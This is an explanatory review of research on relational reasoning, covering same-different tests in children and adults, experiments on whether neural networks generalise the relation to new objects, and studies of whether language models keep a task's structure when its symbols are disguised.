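Adults also often match by shared objects, although they clearly have the concept of sameness. In the adult experiments in *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, 601 people made the relational match on 96% of ordinary trials. Another group saw AA and had to choose between BB, the relational match, and AC, which shares an object with AA. They chose BB only 56% of the time. When all the objects had the same shape and colour and differed only in size, the figure rose to 93%, though the relations were unchanged.

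Eight trials of number or size matching also made adults more likely to choose the relation over the shared object. Eight trials with no correct rule, in which the computer marked answers wrong at random, also had this effect. These random trials could not have taught anyone about sameness, but they may well have discouraged people from matching by shape and colour.

Even adults can fail a test of "same" and "different", although they know what the words mean. In a study that Kroupin and Carey cite, college students saw one pair at a time and had to learn which button went with which relation. After 48 trials with feedback, 52% of them had not reached 70% correct.

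Failure on relational matching does not show that a learner lacks the relational concept. In *Why Would 'Same' Go With 'Same'?*, Kroupin and Carey report that even three-year-olds succeed when someone explains the task to them. Unpublished reports also describe four-year-olds passing without training when the shapes are different, so the usual passing age of five probably depends partly on the materials.

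However, most of the four-year-olds still failed after number or size training, and those who missed the cut-off after number training averaged 51%. They may have needed a clearer hint, or they may have lacked something that the successful children had, but their scores alone cannot show which.

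## Do neural networks trained on a relation apply it to new objects?

Researchers can control which objects a network sees when it learns a relation, which is much harder with a child or a crow. They can then test the same relation on objects that look different. These experiments gave conflicting results for several years, partly because the networks had different earlier training and partly because "same" can mean more than one thing.

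### One set of images, two questions

Many of these experiments start from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems from 2011 that use random closed outlines. In the first problem, the learner must decide whether two outlines are identical apart from their position. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks on each problem with a million images. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial arrangement, such as whether one shape is inside another. They barely beat chance on one of the hardest problems, where one shape is the mirror image of the other, although people had learned it from about six examples.

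The 23 problems use different kinds of image, so something other than the relation could have made some of them harder. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a test with two questions about the same images. Each image shows small square patterns of random pixels, normally two, on a blank background. The first question is whether the patterns are identical, and the second is whether they lie side by side or one above the other. The two answers vary independently, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

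They then varied the size of the patterns, the number of patterns and the size of the image, and trained ten new copies of the same network for each setting. All settings should be about equally easy for a network that learns the rule, but for one that stores examples, the task should get harder as the number of possible images grows.

Every copy of the network learned the arrangement question almost immediately. On the sameness question, some copies never got above chance, even after 20 million images, and more than half failed when the image was larger than 60 by 60 pixels. Networks with more filters or more layers showed the same trend.

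Kim and colleagues inferred that the networks were memorising, but not that they were memorising the patterns. Enlarging the patterns from 4 by 4 to 7 by 7 pixels made no visible difference, even though it raises the number of possible patterns from 65,536 to about 560 trillion. Enlarging the images did make a difference, and it also increases the number of possible relative positions of the two patterns, by a factor of about 45 when the image goes from 30 to 180 pixels across.

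The proposed explanation is that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another. Such a filter can compare any two patterns, but only at one distance and in one direction, so the network needs a separate filter for every arrangement. This explanation fits the learning speeds, but the experiment did not test whether the networks contain these filters.

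A separate experiment tested transfer to a new object with a relation network, which compares the features at every pair of places in an image. There were 12 objects (two shapes in six colours), and training left out one of them. The network reached about 90% accuracy on the training objects but stayed at chance on images with the missing one. When the missing object was a cyan square, for example, the network had seen cyan circles and green squares in training, but this did not help. With only 11 training objects, the network could do well in training by memorising pairs.

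Judging sameness became easy at every image size when the researchers put each pattern in a separate image and fed the two images through identical networks. They concluded that the main difficulty was separating the objects, which brains may do through attention and feedback.

Larger networks soon did better without this help. ResNet-50 learned the SVRT sameness problems in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* (2023) cites accuracy above 99% for deep ResNets on the first problem, where the shallower AlexNet performs at chance. But the test outlines came from the same generator as the training outlines.

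### The same rule with new shapes

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on 28,000 images from the first SVRT problem. They then tested it on images that kept the same-different rule but had the shapes redrawn in nine ways.

Their score is the probability that the network rates a random "same" image as more likely to be "same" than a random "different" image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score does not depend on the network's cutoff between the two answers, which is useful because the best cutoff may move when the shapes change.

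| Test shapes | Score |
|---|---|
| New outlines of the original kind | Above 0.9 |
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines | 0.8 or higher |
| Thicker lines, scrambled polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured lines, filled shapes, joined open squares, arrows | 0.7 or lower |

The network did best on the shapes that looked most like its training images. Changing the colour of the lines alone lowered the score to the lowest band, although colour doesn't affect whether two outlines match.

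Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on nine of the ten kinds of shape and tested them on the tenth. Most scores improved, but every network still did poorly on the joined open squares. In a later experiment, they trained the networks on all ten kinds, and also trained them to judge whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one. They then tested the networks on four new kinds of shape.

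The networks judged left and right almost perfectly on the new shapes, so they could evidently locate the objects. On sameness, they did acceptably only for rectangles, and poorly for straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The connected squares differed from the joined open squares used in training only by an extra horizontal line. In most errors, the networks called different objects the same. Feeding in the two objects separately helped with some shapes but did not solve the problem.

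Puebla and Bowers concluded that the relation was beyond current networks of this type, and that some kind of symbolic machinery might be necessary. In an article in Nautilus, Funke, who worked on the earlier ResNet-50 result, agreed that these networks were not generalising the concept, but advised against claiming that deep convolutional networks in general cannot learn it.

### A network that did generalise

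In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) got much better results from a vision transformer pretrained with the CLIP method to match 400 million images with their captions. They then trained the network on 6,400 same-different images of one kind and tested it on unseen objects of four kinds. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs.

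| Trained on | Squiggles | Written characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Written characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The squiggles are outlines like those in SVRT. After training on them, the network handled the other three kinds almost perfectly, although one of the five runs did much worse. Vision transformers with this pretraining also scored 80% to 90% on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of an object could face different ways and never matched pixel for pixel. ResNets with the same pretraining did not generalise consistently to these scenes.

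Networks trained on photographs or coloured shapes generalised badly to the squiggles, probably because of a confound. In the coloured set, two different objects always differed in shape, colour and texture, so a network could answer every training item correctly by comparing only the colours. "Same colour" is itself a relation, but not the one the task was meant to teach.

Tartaglini and colleagues checked for this with pairs that matched in some features but not others. A transformer trained from scratch on the coloured shapes answered "same" for 86% of the pairs that shared only their colour. The CLIP version answered "same" for only 12% of these pairs, but for 89% of pairs that shared colour and texture but not shape. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so a model trained on them can learn only from shape.

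### Why the two studies disagree

Tartaglini and colleagues also ran their networks on Puebla and Bowers' shapes. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet again generalised poorly, but the CLIP transformer did almost perfectly on seven of the nine sets, failing only on the arrows and the joined open squares. Easier test images therefore cannot explain the better results.

This comparison changed both the architecture and the pretraining, but other results suggest that both matter. A ResNet-50 with CLIP pretraining, trained on squiggles, scored 82% to 87% on the other three kinds of object, well above chance but below the transformer. A transformer with no pretraining could not learn the relation even on squiggles.

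Part of the remaining disagreement concerns what "same" means. The transformer classified every image of the joined open squares as "same", and the "different" pairs in that set are mirror images. On new tests whose "different" pairs were all mirror images, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6% on written characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographed objects. Image training often includes flipped copies of each picture, because flipping an object does not change what it is. The network may therefore have learned to treat mirror images as the same. Its answers are wrong by the test's definition, but they do not show that it failed to compare the objects.

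The transformer also answered "same" to nearly all images in the four harder sets. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that it measures how similar two objects are and applies a cut-off learned from squiggles, which differ a lot from one another. Two rectangles whose heights differ by a few pixels would then count as the same.

A badly placed cut-off explains the "same" answers but not the low scores, which come from a measure that ignores the cut-off. The transformer scored only slightly above chance on rectangles and straight lines, exactly at chance on connected squares, and clearly better on connected circles. Its ratings hardly distinguished some of the different pairs from the identical ones, so it seems to have learned approximate similarity rather than exact identity.

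### Learning how to learn the relation

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* changed the training method instead. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) returned to small convolutional networks without pretraining and trained them on all ten of Puebla and Bowers' kinds of shape. With ordinary training, most scores stayed near 50%, even on new images of the same kinds.

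With the same images, they then used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn each of several related tasks quickly. Training comes in episodes, each with one kind of shape. The network sees 4 to 10 labelled images, adjusts its weights, and then answers three new questions. If θ stands for the starting weights and Lₜ for the error on task t, the method minimises:

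Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one step of learning on the task, and α is the size of that step. Training therefore adjusts the starting weights to improve the network's performance after this step.

A network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on the ten kinds of shape. When it was trained on nine kinds and tested on the tenth, its accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten held-out kinds. The exceptions were arrows, joined open squares and scrambled polygons, though even on the joined squares the network beat chance.

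These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Each episode begins with labelled examples, so a network tested on arrows was presumably given a few labelled arrows first, whereas the networks in Puebla and Bowers' leave-one-out test were given no examples of the shapes they were tested on. A few examples can show that mirror images count as different, which training on other shapes may never reveal. The result shows that a small network can quickly learn the relation for a new kind of shape, which is weaker than applying it with no examples.

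| Study | Network and pretraining | Same-different training | Result on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Relation network, none | 11 of 12 coloured shapes | Chance on the twelfth |
| Puebla and Bowers | ResNet-50, ImageNet | One kind of outline | Good on three new kinds, poor on four |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Vision transformer, CLIP | Squiggles | 97% to 99% on three other kinds |
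| Gupta and colleagues | Six-layer convolutional network, none | Nine kinds of shape, in episodes | About 95% or higher for seven of ten kinds |

### A memory that hides the objects

A designer can also build a network so that the part that makes the decision never receives the objects' features. Webb and colleagues, whose test with held-out characters came up earlier, called their version the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, or ESBN. It receives one image at a time and has a memory with two columns. For each image:

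1. An encoder turns the image into a code, which is a list of numbers.
2. The network compares this code with the codes already in the first column.
3. It retrieves the labels stored beside the matching codes, along with a number showing how good the match is.
4. A controller, which is a recurrent network, receives the label and the match number but not the image's code.
5. The controller also produces a new label, and the memory stores it beside the image's code.

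With AA, the second image matches the first, so the controller receives the first image's label and a high match number. With CC, it receives almost the same input, even if C never appeared in training, so what it learned to do with AA also works for CC. The labels act as placeholders, like the wildcards in a template task.

The ESBN was tested on four tasks. The first two were same-different and relational match-to-sample with pairs. Using pairs avoids the larger differences in variety that helped animals with big arrays. In the third task, a row shows three characters, the next row shows two of them in some order, and the network picks the missing one from four options. In the fourth, the first row follows an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern, and the network completes a second row of different characters with the same pattern.

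The next table gives average accuracy on the same-different task as more of the 100 characters are withheld from training. With 98 withheld, only four training items are possible.

| Network | 50 withheld | 85 withheld | 95 withheld | 98 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.3% |
| Relation network | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 66.8% |
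| Ordinary recurrent network (LSTM) | 99.97% | 96.9% | 69.4% | 54.8% |

The networks achieved these figures with the help of temporal context normalisation, a step that subtracts the average code of all the images in a problem from each image's code and rescales the result. When a problem contains just two identical images, each code equals the average, so the result is all zeros whatever the character is, whereas two different images give non-zero values. The step therefore does much of the comparison before the main network starts. In the match-to-sample task, it normalises each pair separately, which has the same effect.

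Without this step, the ESBN stayed at 50% on same-different, even when no characters were withheld. Webb and colleagues say that longer training or other settings might have helped. The results for all four tasks with 95 characters withheld show where the memory itself makes the most difference:

| Task | Guessing | ESBN | Transformer | ESBN without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 50% | 100% | 100% | 49.8% |
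| Relational match-to-sample | 50% | 95.0% | 79.8% | 51.0% |
| Find the missing character | 25% | 99.7% | 32.1% | 62.0% |
| Complete the pattern | 25% | 99.2% | 67.1% | 95.2% |

The pattern task is the best evidence for the architecture, because without normalisation the ESBN did well on it while the transformer scored only 38.6%. The ESBN also generalised about as well when a random, untrained encoder produced the codes, so it did not depend on learning useful visual features.

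Puebla and Bowers point out that the ESBN receives each object as a separate image, and that the objects are simple characters. The ESBN therefore does not have to find the objects in a picture, which Kim and colleagues considered the main difficulty.

### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

Transitive inference tests a different kind of generalisation, because the objects are familiar and only the pairing is new. In the five-item series used with children (A to E), a network might learn only that each item beats the next, and then have to choose between B and D. A very simple learning rule can choose correctly.

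Suppose the network stores a score for each item and compares two items by subtracting one score from the other. All scores start at 0, and training pushes the difference towards 1 for each of the four pairs. In the first round, A's score rises because A only wins, and E's score falls because E only loses. The scores of B, C and D stay at 0 because training pushes each of them up and down equally.

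In the second round, A is already ahead of B, so that pair needs a smaller correction than the pair B and C. B gains more from beating C than it loses to A, so its score rises. D's score falls because it loses more to C than it gains from beating E. The scores eventually settle at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which puts B ahead of D although the network was never trained on that pair.

This still works if the network can also memorise. Give it an extra weight for each trained pair, and it could answer all four pairs correctly with those weights alone. But gradient descent from zero settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and in this case that solution is a mixture:

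| Solution | Item scores, A to E | Pair weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise the pairs | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Score the items | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Mixture | 0.6, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.8 |

B is still ahead of D, by 0.4. Only a network with no item scores at all would have to guess. (Samuel Lippl, Kenneth Kay and colleagues published a general theory of such effects in 2024.)

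A single exception can undo the order. If the network also learns that E beats A, the five comparisons form a circle in which every item wins once and loses once. The item scores then stay at 0, so the network learns the comparisons through the pair weights alone and can only guess between B and D. A person who knew that the last comparison was an exception could keep the original order.

Choosing B over D is weak evidence that a network has reasoned from B to C to D, since a list of scores, one for each item, would give the same answer. The list also cannot be used to rank a new item F until training includes a comparison with F.

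### Current models on relational matching

Large models that handle both images and text can take a relational test without special training on it. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed such models two sample images labelled with a nonsense word and asked which of two further images the word fitted. Each sample might show a small object, a large one and another small one. One choice showed new objects in the same pattern. The other showed objects from the samples in a different pattern, so a model that relied on shared features would pick the image without the relation.

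GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relation every time. Two smaller models mostly chose the shared objects. GPT-5.4-mini chose the relation 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%, rising to 83% and 100% when instructed to think step by step. The smaller models could evidently use the relation but usually did not without that instruction, much like the four-year-olds who did better after a few trials of matching by number or size.

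In the basic design, all the objects within a sample have the same shape, as do those within the relational choice, while the other choice mixes shapes. A model could therefore choose correctly by looking for a uniform shape and ignoring the pattern of sizes and colours. Minegishi and colleagues kept the shape uniform to show which objects belong together, and expected the task to be much harder otherwise. They also tried a harder relation, equality of number, on which GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5% of the time.

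Models made the relational choice less often after small random changes to the colours and sizes, even though a red object still looked red and a small one still looked small. The largest of these changes reduced the rate of relational choices from about 100% to 92% in Gemma-4-26B, one of the larger open models, and from about 75% to 50% in the smaller Gemma-4-E4B.

In the open models, early layers represented images as similar when they contained the same objects, and later layers did so when the images had the same pattern. The switch came earlier in larger models. Changing the activity of particular attention heads shifted the models' preference between the two choices, which is evidence that these representations affect the answer.

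## Do language models keep the structure of a task when its symbols change?

GPT-5.4 and the other large models that passed the relational matching test had no special training on it, but few of the materials in such a test can be entirely new to them, because their training text contains most words and many puzzles with their solutions. A researcher who trains a small network can keep 98 of 100 characters out of its training set, but nobody can do that with a model that has already processed the alphabet millions of times.

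To test whether a model relies on a task's structure, designers rename the parts of a puzzle, scramble a familiar order or invent new symbols, while keeping the relations the same. They give the model both versions and compare the scores. A model that relies only on the structure should do equally well on both, so a lower score on the changed version suggests that the familiar symbols were helping.

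This reasoning assumes that the disguise does not make the task harder in some other way, but it often does. Strange names may take more effort to read, or add a step such as looking up a position in a list. Some studies therefore test people, as well as models, on both versions.

### One analogy in two alphabets

A letter-string analogy shows how one string changes, and the solver must change a second string in the same way. Here is one in the ordinary alphabet:

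- a b c d → a b c e
- i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, a critique of earlier work on these puzzles, used a shuffled alphabet and printed it above each problem. Its first 13 letters are:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q

The same analogy might now look like this:

- x y l k → x y l w
- t n j r → ?

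In this alphabet, w follows k and q follows r, so the answer is t n j q. A solver that uses the ordinary alphabet will answer t n j s. The relation is still "next in the alphabet", but the ordinary order is now a misleading feature.

### The dispute over GPT-3

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the analogy problems in the study, including letter-string problems. They concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it.

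Hodel and West objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have been trained on similar ones. They shuffled the alphabet and lengthened the step from one letter to two, so that the last letter of x y l k moved two places to give x y l b. The 121 students they tested still did well. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem. It did about as well as before only when it had to delete a repeated letter or sort a string, where every letter of the answer is already in the question.

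Because the alphabet and the step changed together, we can't tell from this result how much of the drop in accuracy came from the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the alphabet. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with other symbols in an invented order. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and their accuracy hardly varied between them. GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%, and all three did much worse on the altered alphabets, especially the ones made of symbols. The gap between people and GPT-4 was smaller on harder problems, such as applying a change in letters to a row of numbers, with people averaging 36% and GPT-4 27%.

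Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. To find the letter two places after k in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate k in a list and count forward, which language models of that time did badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it wrote programs that looked up the letters' positions, without being told to, and did about as well as people.

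In their experiment, GPT-4 without code had to reply with the answer alone, while GPT-4 with code could first work through the problem in writing. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than the code. The counting explanation is also incomplete, because the models in Lewis and Mitchell's study could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. However, an analogy requires several such steps, and a small error rate on each would add up.

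### When new symbols did no harm

Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. In one version they replaced the digits with other symbols, and in another they moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right.

| | Digits | Other symbols | Gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
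| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

New symbols made almost no difference to the GPT models' performance, although the same models did badly with new alphabets. A likely reason is that the symbol grids depended only on which entries were the same, while the letter strings also required learning a new order and ignoring the old one. Because the symbols have no natural order, Lewis and Mitchell left out grids in which the digits increase, so the first two columns do not cover exactly the same problems.

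Moving the gap greatly reduced the models' accuracy, even though the digits and rules stayed the same. When the gap is at the end, a model only has to continue the text, as it was trained to do. A designer who changed only the symbols would have concluded that the models handled these grids robustly.

The GPT models in this dispute are several generations old, and later evidence comes mostly from related puzzles. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) used analogies between words and arbitrary symbols. In one, "horse" goes with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks, and the solver has to find the symbols for "human". The number of symbols gives the number of legs, and asterisks indicate a mammal, so the answer is two asterisks. The best model matched people in every version of this task. In a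 second task, only the relations between the words mattered, such as square to rectangle. There, adding an irrelevant line or reordering the examples hurt the models' performance more than people's.

### Measuring the drop

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, turned the comparison into a benchmark with two scores. The first, Γ, is a model's accuracy with the original symbols. The researchers then replace the symbols and measure the accuracy again, calling it Γ_M. The second score is the difference:

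Δ = Γ − Γ_M

In binary arithmetic, for example, 101 + 1 = 110. If A stands for 0 and B for 1, the same sum is BAB + B = BBA. A model that adds by rule should get both right, and its Δ should be close to 0.

The tasks included ordinary arithmetic, arithmetic in other number bases, word problems, and inferring rules from examples. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasoned step by step had the highest average Γ of any single model, at 0.54. A system of several cooperating agents reached 0.60. Inferring a mathematical function from numerical examples was the hardest task, followed by arithmetic in other bases, where averages were below 0.1.

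Replacing the numbers usually hurt performance more than replacing the operation signs. For Llama-3.3-70B, Δ was 0.42 for numbers and 0.11 for signs. This is plausible, since "7 + 5" and "12" appear together in training data far more often than any particular sum in letters does.

Ma and colleagues call Δ a "memory dependence" score, but it is hard to interpret alone. A fall from 80% to 50% and a fall from 30% to 0 both give a Δ of 0.30, although the first model still solves most of the problems it solved before and the second solves none. A model that fails every problem in both versions gets a perfect Δ of 0. The published Γ and Δ tables also cannot cover the same tasks, because Qwen2.5-72B has an average Γ of 0.28 but a Δ of 0.42 for numbers, and a score cannot fall by more than its starting value.

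Two further experiments are easier to interpret. Computer science students scored 97% on a bit-manipulation task with replaced symbols, so replacing the symbols did not make that task unreasonable. On a more complicated task with replaced strings, they scored only 47%. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on items with replaced symbols. Its accuracy on the bit task rose from 13% to 60%, but the model did not improve on a task with a different replacement, so it had apparently learned only that particular replacement.

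Other studies suggest the kind of replacement matters. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, a 2026 study of logic problems, models did as well with invented names for logical operators as with the usual ones if they had enough room to write out their reasoning. *Semantic Deception* (2025) replaced digits and operators with symbols that already meant something else, such as ordinary words. These misleading meanings made even reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, much less accurate on very simple sums.

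*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones, then asked nine models questions that required reasoning about the text. All nine did significantly worse on questions where the replacement changed the correct answer. Only three did significantly worse where the answer stayed the same, and the changes ranged from a fall of 6.0 percentage points to a rise of 1.5. Unfamiliar names in the text therefore cannot explain most of the decline, which occurred mainly when the models also had to give an unfamiliar answer.

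### Plans with meaningless names

Planning problems are well suited to tests that disguise a task by renaming its parts, because a computer can check every solution. Each problem lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the conditions and effects of each action. In a delivery problem, for example, a "drive" action moves a truck between two connected cities. If the words "drive", "truck" and "city" are each replaced throughout with their own random string, the same sequence of moves still solves the problem.

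Early language models depended heavily on the names used in a task. Blocksworld is a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, and "Mystery Blocksworld" is the same problem with the names disguised. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that earlier models trained to follow instructions scored close to zero on the disguised version. The paper also looks for the causes inside newer models.

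*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the action and relation names replaced. The model solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of the problems, respectively. It never refused a problem, but as more names were replaced, it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current situation. With only 40 problems, the small differences between neighbouring levels mean little, but the fall from 27 to 16 is substantial.

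Newer models lose much less performance when a task's symbols change. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems of eight types and replaced every name with a random string. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
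| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The last row is a control. Conventional planning programs ignore what the names mean, so their unchanged scores confirm that the disguise did not change the underlying problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many disguised problems as the prize-winning program in that row. But it wrote much more reasoning on them than on the problems with ordinary names, so the number solved understates how much ordinary names helped it.

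The researchers could read that reasoning, which showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a problem from its structure despite the disguise. It could tell, for example, that a set of random strings described Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. It regularly recognised four of the eight problem types and never recognised the other four. It lost 7 problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition had kept its score up, it should have lost more on the types it did not recognise.

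### Known languages in a new spelling

Linguistics olympiads set school students puzzles about languages they do not know. A puzzle gives some phrases with translations, and the student must work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. A language model may already know the language, in which case it can answer without working out the grammar. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh after researchers had removed the information needed to work out the answer.

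*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) respells the languages in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. A careless respelling can destroy the rule that a puzzle tests. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use. The form is -siz after e and i, -sız after a and ı, -suz after o and u, and -süz after ö and ü. The two vowels that share a form have the same lip shape and tongue position (front or back). If a designer simply swaps e with a, -siz comes after a and i, while -sız comes after e and ı. The vowels in each of these new pairs differ in tongue position, so the pattern looks arbitrary. Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle. For the Turkish puzzle, they allowed pairs of vowels to swap with each other but kept each pair together. Two medallists from the international olympiad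 checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original puzzles. After respelling, the best score was 0.48, by GPT-5. Scores tended to fall more for widely spoken languages, at least on the harder puzzles, as one would expect if knowledge of the language had helped. Models also scored lower after respelling on five new puzzles that were not yet online, so they cannot simply have been recalling published answers.

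People also do worse with unfamiliar spelling. In a randomised trial with 172 people and six of the easier puzzles, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower with the new spelling. On the same puzzles, accuracy fell by about 8.6 points for models overall but only 5.8 for reasoning models. Most of the reasoning models' drop on these easier puzzles could therefore come from the awkward spelling rather than from lost knowledge.

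The new spellings might also split into less useful tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. Khouja and colleagues forced one model to process the text letter by letter, and its score did not improve. However, that model scored below 0.09 even on the original puzzles, so any effect of the tokens would have been hard to detect.

Models have since improved on puzzles of this kind. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 international olympiad while the problems were still secret, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The problems concerned languages with very little written material, and the researchers' analysis suggests that the models' slight knowledge of these languages does not explain their success. The olympiad's jury marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. Claude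 Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. The researchers did not respell the problems, so the result does not show how much respelling would now lower scores.

### A new rule in every task

In all these disguised tasks, the rule stays the same while the symbols change. In ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, the colours and squares stay the same but every puzzle has a new rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid.

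This design prevents some shortcuts. The rule from one puzzle will not solve the next, so memorised solutions are of little use. The solver also has to produce a whole grid, so it has no answer options to compare.

Surface features can still be informative when every puzzle has a new rule. Suppose the rule is to keep only the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example happens to be red. "Keep the red shape" then fits the examples equally well, and the two rules give different answers only if the largest shape in the test grid is another colour. Designers have to check each puzzle for such coincidences. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles can also learn which kinds of rule their designers favour, even if it never sees the same rule twice.

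*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate new rules as computer programs, each with a second program that reverses it. A pair passes if the second program recovers the original input. One rule moves the item at position i in a list of length n to position i × k, wrapping around at the end of the list, where k is the smallest number above 1 that shares no factor with n. For a list of 14 items, k is 3.

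The check confirms that the two programs agree, but not that the examples fit only one rule. Lists of 8 and 14 items both give k = 3, so examples of those lengths would also fit "always multiply by 3". A list of 7 items, for which k is 2, would separate the two rules. On a sample of these tasks, the best model tested scored 39.8% and people scored 68.5%.

On ARC-AGI itself, the best models have almost nothing left to gain. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, released a harder second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026. The third consists of small games without instructions, in which a player must discover the goal as well as the rules. At its launch, the leading models all scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. These are some of the results from October and November 2026:

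| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The last two models do well on the grids but very poorly on the games, so a model that can infer a rule from examples it is given may still fail when it has to gather the examples itself.

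The ARC-AGI-3 games depend on memory as well as reasoning, although ARC Prize says in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that they "isolate abstract reasoning". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let the model keep notes from one move to the next. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%, even at a lower effort setting. The rules of the games were the same both times, so the first score greatly understated the model's ability to work them out.

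### Right once or right every time

Most of these scores are averages, which can hide cases where a model solves one version of a problem but fails another. Khouja and colleagues therefore also scored each model on its worst version of each question, and GPT-5's score fell from 0.48 to 0.29. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because the lowest of several scores will be below their average even if the differences are due to chance.

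Such a gap can appear even on easy questions. For example, a model might answer 97% of them correctly on a single try, but get all five close variants right for only 86% of them.

Such a gap could arise because a model fails the same few questions whenever the wording changes, which would suggest that it depends on the wording, or because it makes rare, random slips on any question. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each version correctly would get all five versions of a question right only 86% of the time. A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by asking the identical question as many times as there are variants. If the model is less consistent across variants than across repeats, the change of wording is causing the extra inconsistency.

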